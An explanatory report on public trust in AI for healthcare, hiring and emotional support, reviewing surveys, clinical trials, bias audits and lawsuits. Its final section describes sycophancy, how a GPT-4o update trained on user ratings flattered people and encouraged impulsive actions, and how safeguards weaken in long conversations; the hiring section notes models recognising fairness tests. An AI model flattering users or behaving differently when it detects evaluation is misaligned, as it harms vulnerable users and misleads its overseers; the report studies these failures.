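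Americans' opinions of AI in healthcare depend heavily on the task. Pew asked whether AI should do each of eight tasks alone, do it with a final human review, or have no part in it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 78 percent were open to AI translating for patients, including 26 percent who would let it translate alone. At the other extreme, 46 percent wanted AI kept out of decisions on insurance claims, and 5 percent would let it decide alone. When Pew asked about diagnosis and treatment in people's own care, 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI and 30 percent were comfortable. Respondents split evenly on whether health outcomes would be better (37 percent) or worse (36 percent).

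A few months later, Gallup found Americans more comfortable with AI in medicine than Pew had. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Gallup's question specified this safeguard, while Pew's question about comfort seems not to have, which may explain most of the difference.

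Americans have not become more favorable toward AI in medicine as the technology has improved. About six in ten were already uncomfortable with it in Pew's 2022 survey, when 38 percent expected it to improve patients' outcomes and 33 percent expected it to worsen them, according to Healthcare Dive. In Ohio State University's surveys, the share open to AI in their care fell from 52 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2026. Opinion has changed most among adults under 30. The share of them who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29 to 45 percent between Pew's two surveys.

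### How a tired doctor changes the answer

Most of these questions leave people to imagine the human alternative. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a survey of 2,093 British adults, asked half its sample which they would trust more to get the right outcome, AI or a doctor. The other half compared AI with a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift.

| Task | Trust a doctor more than AI | Trust a tired doctor more than AI | Trust AI more than a tired doctor |
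|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological therapy | 78% | 55% | 12% |
| Setting priorities in an emergency department | 65% | 50% | 16% |
| Predicting who is at risk of a stroke | 58% | 45% | 18% |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 40% | 24% |

AI lost every comparison, but a few words about the doctor's day lowered the doctor's score by 11 to 23 points. People evidently consider how well the doctor is likely to perform when reminded to, and otherwise seem to assume the doctor is well rested.

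The same survey suggests that people care more about how well AI performs than about principle, though both matter. Asked which feeling about AI in clinical tasks was closest to their own, 39 percent chose anxiety about safety and accuracy, and 24 percent chose concern that healthcare would feel less human. But 36 percent said a professional would always have to review AI's decisions about their care, and only 23 percent would drop the review once AI had proved more accurate than professionals.

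### Translation and scans

Translation is the task people accept most readily, and its errors can be dangerous. Taira and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, had native speakers check translations of common discharge instructions into seven languages. The software kept the meaning 94 percent of the time in Spanish but only 55 percent in Armenian, where advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile. Newer language models translate much better, though Brewster and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT matched professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but fell short of them in Haitian Creole.

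A patient who needs a translation is unlikely to notice errors in it. Pew interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so its 78 percent figure reflects the views of few of the patients most at risk. For these patients, the alternative may be a bilingual relative or no interpreter at all, which is a reason to use the software. But the public's ease with AI translation probably reflects how harmless the task sounds more than the software's record in the rarer languages.

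Acceptance of AI in reading scans has much better support. At least about half of Americans are open to AI analysing and explaining scans and test results if a human reviews its work, and researchers have tested almost exactly that arrangement. In the Swedish MASAI trial, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, marked suspicious areas and sent only the riskiest scans to two radiologists. One radiologist read the rest, so no woman's result came from the software alone.

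Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. False alarms were about equally common (1.5 percent with AI and 1.4 percent with standard screening), and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings.

Some tumours would never have caused illness, and treating them does harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily good. A better test is how many women develop cancer between screenings, after a clear result. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a substantial increase. Nobody yet knows whether using AI will reduce deaths.

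The British respondents trusted AI most to detect skin cancer, which also involves reading images. Within medicine, then, people are least wary of AI for a task similar to those with the strongest trial evidence.

### Software that predicts who needs care

Hospitals also use software that patients never see to predict which patients will become seriously ill. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold American hospitals a model that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It therefore missed 1,709 cases, about two-thirds of the total, and about seven in eight of the stays it flagged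 did not involve sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) later found a likely reason. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 87 percent of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53 percent of the time when they counted only predictions made before staff had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Guessing would give 50 percent. The model had relied largely on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it looked accurate but gave them little new information.

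Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. Other systems have done better. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied one called TREWS in five American hospitals. After adjusting for how ill patients were, they found that patients were about 19 percent less likely to die if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours than if it went unconfirmed for longer. However, response times were not randomized, and wards that answer alerts promptly may also be better in other ways.

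A second failure came from a commercial algorithm that predicted patients' future medical costs well but was used to judge how much care they needed. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Without the bias, the Black share of patients above that score would have risen from 18 to 47 percent.

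The algorithm did not use race as an input, but its data still introduced bias. Respondents in Pew's 2022 survey who expected AI to reduce bias mostly thought it would judge from data without being influenced by a patient's characteristics, according to IT-Online. Those who doubted that AI would help often pointed to the human biases behind the programming, which is closer to what happened.

The researchers and the manufacturer cut the bias by 84 percent by changing the algorithm's target from cost alone to a combination of cost and health. Patients had no way to discover the problem themselves, because nobody is told about a programme that an algorithm did not offer them. Hardly any patients knew there was anything to distrust, though distrust of such software would have been justified.

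### Has distrust of AI diagnosis fallen behind the technology?

AI models now diagnose written cases very well. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 the records of just under 80 patients from a Boston emergency department. Using only what staff knew when each patient arrived, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for two experienced doctors. Much stronger models have appeared since.

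*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study that OpenAI took part in, tested AI in ordinary practice across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. Some clinicians had an OpenAI model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that these clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. Their patients did not report significantly better recoveries.

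King's College London cites a much worse figure, from research in which chatbots misdiagnosed up to 80 percent of early cases. The two sets of results measure different things. In the research King's cites, the models had to list all the plausible diagnoses from limited information, and they did much better at naming the final diagnosis once they had the test results. Missing a possibility matters because a doctor may never order the test for it, but it is not the same as giving a patient the wrong diagnosis.

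On this evidence, distrust lags behind what AI can do with a written case, because discomfort has stayed at about 60 percent while performance has risen steeply. People may still be right about their own care, because a patient gets whichever tool the clinic has bought, used by a doctor with ten minutes to spare, and far fewer studies measure how AI performs in those conditions. Doctors may also rely on the tool too much or lose skills by using it, and many of them worry about this.

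### What happens when patients ask a chatbot

The gap between a model's knowledge and its usefulness is widest when no doctor is involved. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), an Oxford study, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. It randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use, which for most people meant a search engine.

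| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full description | 95% | 56% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 35% | Under 45% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people who didn't, and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

The conversations show where knowledge was lost. Users left out important symptoms, as patients do, and the chatbots often failed to ask about them. When a chatbot did suggest the right condition, users often chose a different suggestion. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency help.

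The three models, which date from 2024, already named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given all the facts, so the greater medical knowledge of newer models could not have closed most of the gap. A chatbot that asked the questions a good nurse asks might close most of it.

Recognising an emergency is a more serious test. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the chatbot on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52 percent of the emergencies, it advised less urgent care than it should have. It usually recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, which look like emergencies, but it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes or approaching respiratory failure to see a doctor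 within a day or two. In borderline cases, it was also much more likely to change its advice if the description mentioned a friend or relative who played down the symptoms.

Critics replied that the test was too much like an exam. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026) notes that the chatbot had to choose one of four lettered answers and could not ask questions. When its researchers gave five other models similar cases as ordinary messages and let them answer freely, the models handled the diabetic emergency correctly every time, and their success with a severe asthma attack rose from 48 to 80 percent. So the 52 percent is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies when people use it at home. Still, it would be alarming if a nurse missed one severe asthma attack in five, and the criticism doesn't apply to the Oxford study, whose participants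 also wrote ordinary messages.

In the King's survey, 21 percent of those who had used AI for health advice, or about 9 percent of all the adults surveyed, had at some point decided against seeking professional help because of something a chatbot said. Many of them probably had minor illnesses such as colds and were right not to seek help, but we can't tell from a survey which of them should have.

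### Why people consult what they distrust

Despite this discomfort, 29 percent of Americans use AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17 percent in 2024, according to a poll by the health research organisation KFF reported in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026).

The contradiction is partly only apparent, because the people who are uncomfortable with AI in medicine and the people who use chatbots for health seem to be largely different. In Pew's June survey, 60 percent of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their diagnosis and treatment, and 34 percent used chatbots for health. Those shares add up to less than 100 percent, so the two groups could be entirely separate. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 60 percent of people who were more excited than concerned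 about AI used chatbots for health, against 21 percent of those who were more concerned.

Practical reasons, rather than trust, explain that 21 percent. According to Digital Health Insights, 48 percent of users in an earlier Pew survey called AI health information convenient but only 18 percent called it highly accurate, and in a separate Gallup survey only 4 percent strongly trusted it. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that among Americans who had recently used AI for health, 27 percent had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14 percent could not. A quarter of British users said they were waiting too long for the health service.

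Asking a chatbot for advice also differs from being treated by one, because the user chooses when to ask and can ignore the answer. Slovic's research suggests that people tolerate risks better when they take them voluntarily and feel in control. More than half of American users consult AI before or after seeing a doctor, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). People are stricter when AI would make the decision. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), 63 percent would trust only a human to adjust their medicines.

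People can reasonably consult a source they only half trust if they check it. But the Oxford participants were free to weigh the chatbot's advice as they liked, and having it didn't improve their results. Although 95 percent of Pew's health users found the information at least somewhat helpful, this may not show that it helped them, since the Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot didn't notice the loss.

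### Insurance claims and the nH Predict lawsuit

The most prominent lawsuit over AI in medicine is about insurance claims, where Americans least want AI. It concerns Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American public insurance for older people. After a hospital stay, many patients need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients.

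Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died, and his estate became the lead plaintiff in a class action filed in November 2023. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former insurance executive who is now a critic of the industry.

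The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm's predictions in place of doctors' judgement, knowing that few patients would appeal. UnitedHealth says nH Predict only helps staff and families plan care, and that its medical directors decide on coverage. Internal documents show that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 17 days, that would be a margin of about four hours. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022, as the company automated more of the process. The timing suggests that the algorithm may have caused the increase, but doesn't prove it.

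The "90 percent error rate" that made the case famous is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Nobody has established the error rate for all refusals, since only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, according to the complaint. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which suggests the overall rate is below 90 percent.

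Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12 percent of the refusals, and that more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. Roughly one refusal in ten was reversed (0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096). Both people and software made these decisions, and some reversals followed new paperwork, so this figure is closer to an industry baseline than to a failure rate for AI.

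The public's reluctance looks well placed here, though the harm may not come from poor predictions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of the typical stay is too short for about half of patients, which is harmless when the forecast is used for planning but cruel when it is used as a limit. The insurer also saves money whenever it enforces the limit. A more accurate model would fix neither problem, and an insurer can do much the same using human reviewers. Cigna, which faces a separate suit, allegedly had its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second.

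In February 2025, the judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. By late September 2026, UnitedHealth had been forced to hand over internal information. The company's policy documents had told patients that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions, and the remaining dispute is about whether they did. A court could therefore decide the case without ruling on how accurate nH Predict was.

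## Is distrust of AI in hiring borne out?

Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who say AI performs worse than people fell by five to seven points for driving, financial advice and medical advice, but hardly changed for hiring recommendations. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71 percent of US adults opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. Around two-thirds would not want to apply for a job if AI helped decide who got it, according to Tech Brew's *Survey finds most Americans say no to use of AI in hiring* (2023). They worried about systemic bias and the loss of a personal touch.

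Job applicants have similar doubts. ICT Business' *Only a Quarter of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* reports an early 2025 Gartner survey of 2,918 candidates. Only 26 percent trusted AI to evaluate them fairly, while 52 percent believed it was screening their applications. In a 2023 poll cited by StaffingHub, 49 percent of employed job seekers thought AI tools were more biased than human recruiters. Yet nearly half of Pew's respondents thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way. Both views can be right, because software can apply the same unfair rule to every applicant.

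Few applicants seem to want AI out of hiring. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, surveyed 1,200 US workers in May 2026 and found that 63 percent had been through an AI interview. Only 19 percent wanted less AI in hiring, and 44 percent wanted employers to disclose it upfront, according to Film Television Auditions' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*. Greenhouse has an interest in that result, but it also estimated that 70 percent of job seekers weren't told about the AI, which reflects poorly on its customers.

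Unlike robot childcare, AI screening of job applicants is widespread. In *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a 2026 survey by the résumé-writing service MyPerfectResume, 65 percent of employers said AI rejects some applicants before any person looks at them.

### How software screens an application

Screening usually begins with parsing, in which software sorts a résumé into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. The software may miss experience listed in an unusual layout, or record two years of caring for a parent as an unexplained gap. An employer can delete the name at this stage, but the remaining text may still reveal the applicant's demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical paper that also reviews hiring audits, cites evidence of this in the prose of anonymised résumés.

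The software then scores how well the résumé fits the job. One method turns the résumé and the job advertisement into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. Another asks a language model for a score. A third trains a model on past applications, which can teach it past prejudices. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". It had been trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men.

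Next, the software ranks the applicants or rejects everyone below a cut-off, so a tiny difference in score can decide whether a recruiter sees a résumé. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models as recruiters, found that the models were generally good at picking the stronger candidate from a group of two or four, but that the order of the résumés biased their choices.

Some employers also use AI to assess interviews. Applicants may record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes this format as replacing many face-to-face interviews. Software that analyses the answers typically converts speech to text first, and this step is less accurate for some speakers than others. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2020) found that five commercial systems got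 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, but any remaining errors go into the applicant's score.

American regulators use a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, the four-fifths rule, to spot bias in hiring results. A selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs and go through three stages, one of which is a résumé scorer. At each stage, the employer keeps 50 percent of the remaining men and 45 percent of the remaining women. Each stage passes the rule, because 45 / 50 = 0.90, so an employer that checked only its résumé scorer would find nothing wrong. But 125 men (1,000 × 0.5³) and only 91 women (1,000 × 0.45³) get through all three stages, and 91 / 125 = 0.73,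 so the whole process fails.

Overall rates can hide bias. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service's seven-stage process. Overall results looked equal, but the auditors found disparities by age, by salary and among people who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group.

The rule can't show why a gap exists, since the groups may differ in experience. Audits with paired applications avoid this problem.

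### Same résumé, different name

Economists developed this method to test human employers, and they found racial discrimination. In the best-known study, from 2004, fictitious applicants with typically white names got callbacks about 9.7 percent of the time, compared with about 6.5 percent for those with typically Black names. That ratio of 0.67 would fail the four-fifths rule. Quillian and colleagues (2017) pooled American experiments going back to 1989 and found no decline in discrimination against Black applicants.

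Early tests of language models found similar bias. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) matched over 500 résumés with job descriptions using three models that score how similar texts are. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of tests and women's names in only 11 percent, and Black men fared worst.

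Newer chatbots behave differently. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications for real entry-level job postings and had the models answer yes or no to a phone interview. The two profiles in each pair differed only in a typically Black or white name. These are some of their results, along with the gaps they cite for human employers:

| Who decided | Advantage for white names (percentage points) |
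|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago, 2004 study | +3.2 |
| 108 large US companies, 2022 study | +1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, released 2023 | +2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, released 2024 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, released 2024 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, released 2026 | −0.1 (could be chance) |

No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black ones. Similarly, the 2023 model favoured men, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers trying to train out bias first overcorrected and then came closer to neutral. But only one of the 14 models they tested was from 2023, so the evidence for a change of direction depends on that one model.

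An average gap also understates how much a name can matter to one applicant. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. By my calculation, it favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the white name in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, though each one left an applicant without an interview. *Can AI Judge You?* found much the same with Indian names. Surnames had no significant effect overall, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply.

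Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The effect of a candidate's position in a list was about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

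A model might behave well in such a test because it recognises the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The researchers therefore also ran a disguised version, in which the applications varied in quality as real ones do. In that version, the models volunteered that explanation only 2 percent of the time, and their rankings still showed no detectable racial gap.

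These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the software employers use is unbiased. A commercial product may contain an older model or one trained on a company's own records, and applicants reveal their background through more than their names. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 base résumés in their hiring tests. In an earlier audit, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the direction of bias changed with the model and the résumé, so an employer would have to test its own system on its own jobs.

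### An advantage for AI-written applications

Language models also favour applications written by language models. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Most models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17 to 63 percent.

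The choice of chatbot also matters, but less. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters and nine scored them. Every evaluator gave the lowest marks to letters from small models that applicants can run free on a laptop. In the worst combination, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters. The preferences were much weaker when evaluators could also see a CV. Style seems to be the cause, since evaluators gave higher marks for features such as readability and closeness to the wording of the job advertisement.

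An employer that checks its hiring results by race and sex would miss this bias. Human recruiters may also lose information when everyone's cover letter is polished. Pagan and colleagues cite research on a freelance marketplace where AI-written applications became such a poor guide to ability that employers hired highly able workers 19 percent less often.

### What the Workday case has established

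In the leading American lawsuit over AI hiring, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday sells recruiting software to more than 11,500 organisations, and Mobley says that employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued in 2023, and no court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

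The rulings so far concern who can sue whom. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court held Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly count as the employers' agent, since they may have delegated rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025, the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group, under a standard that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar". Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in 2026 a judge also let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

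More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes, which could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from 112 that had. If that is right, it weakens the case against the software, but it is Workday's account of the evidence. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

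Applicants suing Eightfold AI over secret scores allege that credit-reporting law entitles them to see and dispute what the company compiled about them. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, though it denied wrongdoing. That case came to light because an applicant applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only as the younger person, a test few rejected applicants would think to run.

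### When AI conducts the interview

The best evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from real job interviews in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs. They randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and said at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter decided whether to offer the job after reviewing the interview and a standardised test.

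| Outcome | Result with an AI interviewer, compared with a human |
|---|---|
| Job offers | 9.73% against 8.70% of applicants, a 12% increase |
| Applicants who started the job | 18% increase |
| Applicants still employed after a month | 17% increase |
| Applicants reporting gender discrimination | 3.30% against 5.98% |

The AI interviews went better than the company's recruiters had expected. In a survey, 61 percent of the recruiters predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15 percent predicted more job offers. The AI covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of the human ones, so recruiters had more information to judge applicants by. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after human ones.

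Recruiters evaluated the interviews they had conducted, while AI interviews went to recruiters who had not taken part, so some of the higher marks may also reflect a preference for judging a recording over one's own conversation. The figures on discrimination are less certain than those on jobs, because only 14 percent of the applicants invited to the survey completed it. The AI had technical problems in 7 percent of its interviews, and 5 percent of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to a machine. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.

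Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since they could often talk to it immediately. The way the company offered the choice may have mattered too. Remote applicants who didn't answer their invitation got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked before asking which interviewer they preferred. Among remote applicants, 82 percent chose the AI, compared with 69 percent at the walk-in centres, where human recruiters asked the question. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores on average, so some may have hoped for an easier interviewer.

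The experiment undermines the objection that a machine can't conduct a decent interview, at least for what Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* calls high-volume, structured roles. It doesn't test the objection to machines making hiring decisions, because people made those decisions. Applicants in the Philippines knew that a person would review their interview, whereas Eriksson's participants rated hiring without any human review.

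### Rejections that applicants can't contest

The public's strongest reason for distrust, reduced accountability, fits the record well. In Eriksson's survey, more people said that hiring without human review reduces accountability than called it risky. In the Workday case, thousands of people suspect that software rejected them, but few can find out whether it even scored them. Workday holds the employers responsible, and an employer could just as easily blame the software. Half of the 1,066 American job seekers surveyed by Enhancv, a résumé-building company, had received at least one rejection in the past year without hearing from a human. Human recruiters can also reject people without explanation, but biased software can affect applicants at every employer that buys it.

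The fear of bias matches the evidence less closely. Amazon's tool and the 2024 audit support it, but the best tests of recent models find racial gaps that are small, absent or in the opposite direction. Applicants can also be treated unfairly because of their place in a list or the chatbot they used, so people who expect racial prejudice may be right that the software is unfair but wrong about the cause. None of the polls described here asked about list position or choice of chatbot.

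Telling people how badly human recruiters have done would probably reduce distrust of AI a little, but it would not persuade everyone. People in the King's College survey trusted a doctor less when the question described the doctor as tired, and a reminder of the 2004 experiment might lower trust in recruiters too. In Pew's survey, however, 71 percent opposed AI making final hiring decisions, and nearly half thought it would treat applicants more equally. Those shares add up to well over 100 percent, so close to a fifth of Americans must have held both views. For them, evidence that AI is more even-handed would only confirm what they already believe.

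## What has gone wrong when people turn to AI for emotional support?

Emotional support in a crisis was the only one of the eight uses compared earlier that people rated above neutral, yet several families blame conversations of this kind for a death. The rating depends on the wording. People surveyed by Eriksson and colleagues accepted AI for "emotional support during personal crises" but not an AI psychologist as a "main source of mental health support". The second question adds both a professional title and the words "main source", and people may have been rejecting either one. In practice the two uses overlap, since ChatGPT may be the main source of support for someone who tells it about their panic attacks every night.

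That survey dates from 2025, and polls taken since the lawsuits became widely known are less favourable. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey from June 2026 in which more Americans said that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness than said that they help. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, gives the split as 39 to 19 percent for loneliness and 36 to 17 percent for depression. Many people were unsure. In Britain, King's College London found that 42 percent thought asking chatbots for health advice was bad for people's mental health, and 31 percent thought it was good.

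These polls don't prove that opinion has turned, because none of them repeated Eriksson's question. Someone can believe that chatbots do lonely people more harm than good and still think an adult should be free to talk to one.

Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support or other help with their mental health, as have almost half of users in severe distress (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*). Among American teenagers, 12 percent get emotional support or advice from chatbots and 16 percent use them for casual conversation (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). A 2025 Common Sense Media survey, which asked about AI companions more broadly, found that 72 percent of teenagers had tried one and about half used one regularly.

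### How a chatbot learns to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. It can come from training, in which the model writes many answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of those signals reflect what people like, which includes being agreed with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one.

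The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

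OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, while the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval, which had helped cause the fault, now also helped hide it. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

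After the withdrawal, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which plaintiffs in later lawsuits also describe as dangerously agreeable. Many users were fond of the model, and so many complained when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so a company that trains on such ratings will tend to reinforce the sycophancy. Because the participants were not in crisis, the experiment doesn't show how often sycophancy worsens delusions or depression.

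### What happens in long conversations

Chatbots have safeguards for people in distress, such as referring them to a crisis line. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that these safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules. People who confide in it for hours are the most likely to reach that point.

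Agreement and length reinforce each other because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with curiosity may strengthen the belief without endorsing it. His next message then assumes the belief is true, and the next reply may do the same. Despair can deepen in the same way. If a girl writes that nobody cares about her, a sympathetic reply may accept the claim, whereas a friend would dispute it or visit her. A friend also gets tired, notices that she has stopped eating and can ring her parents.

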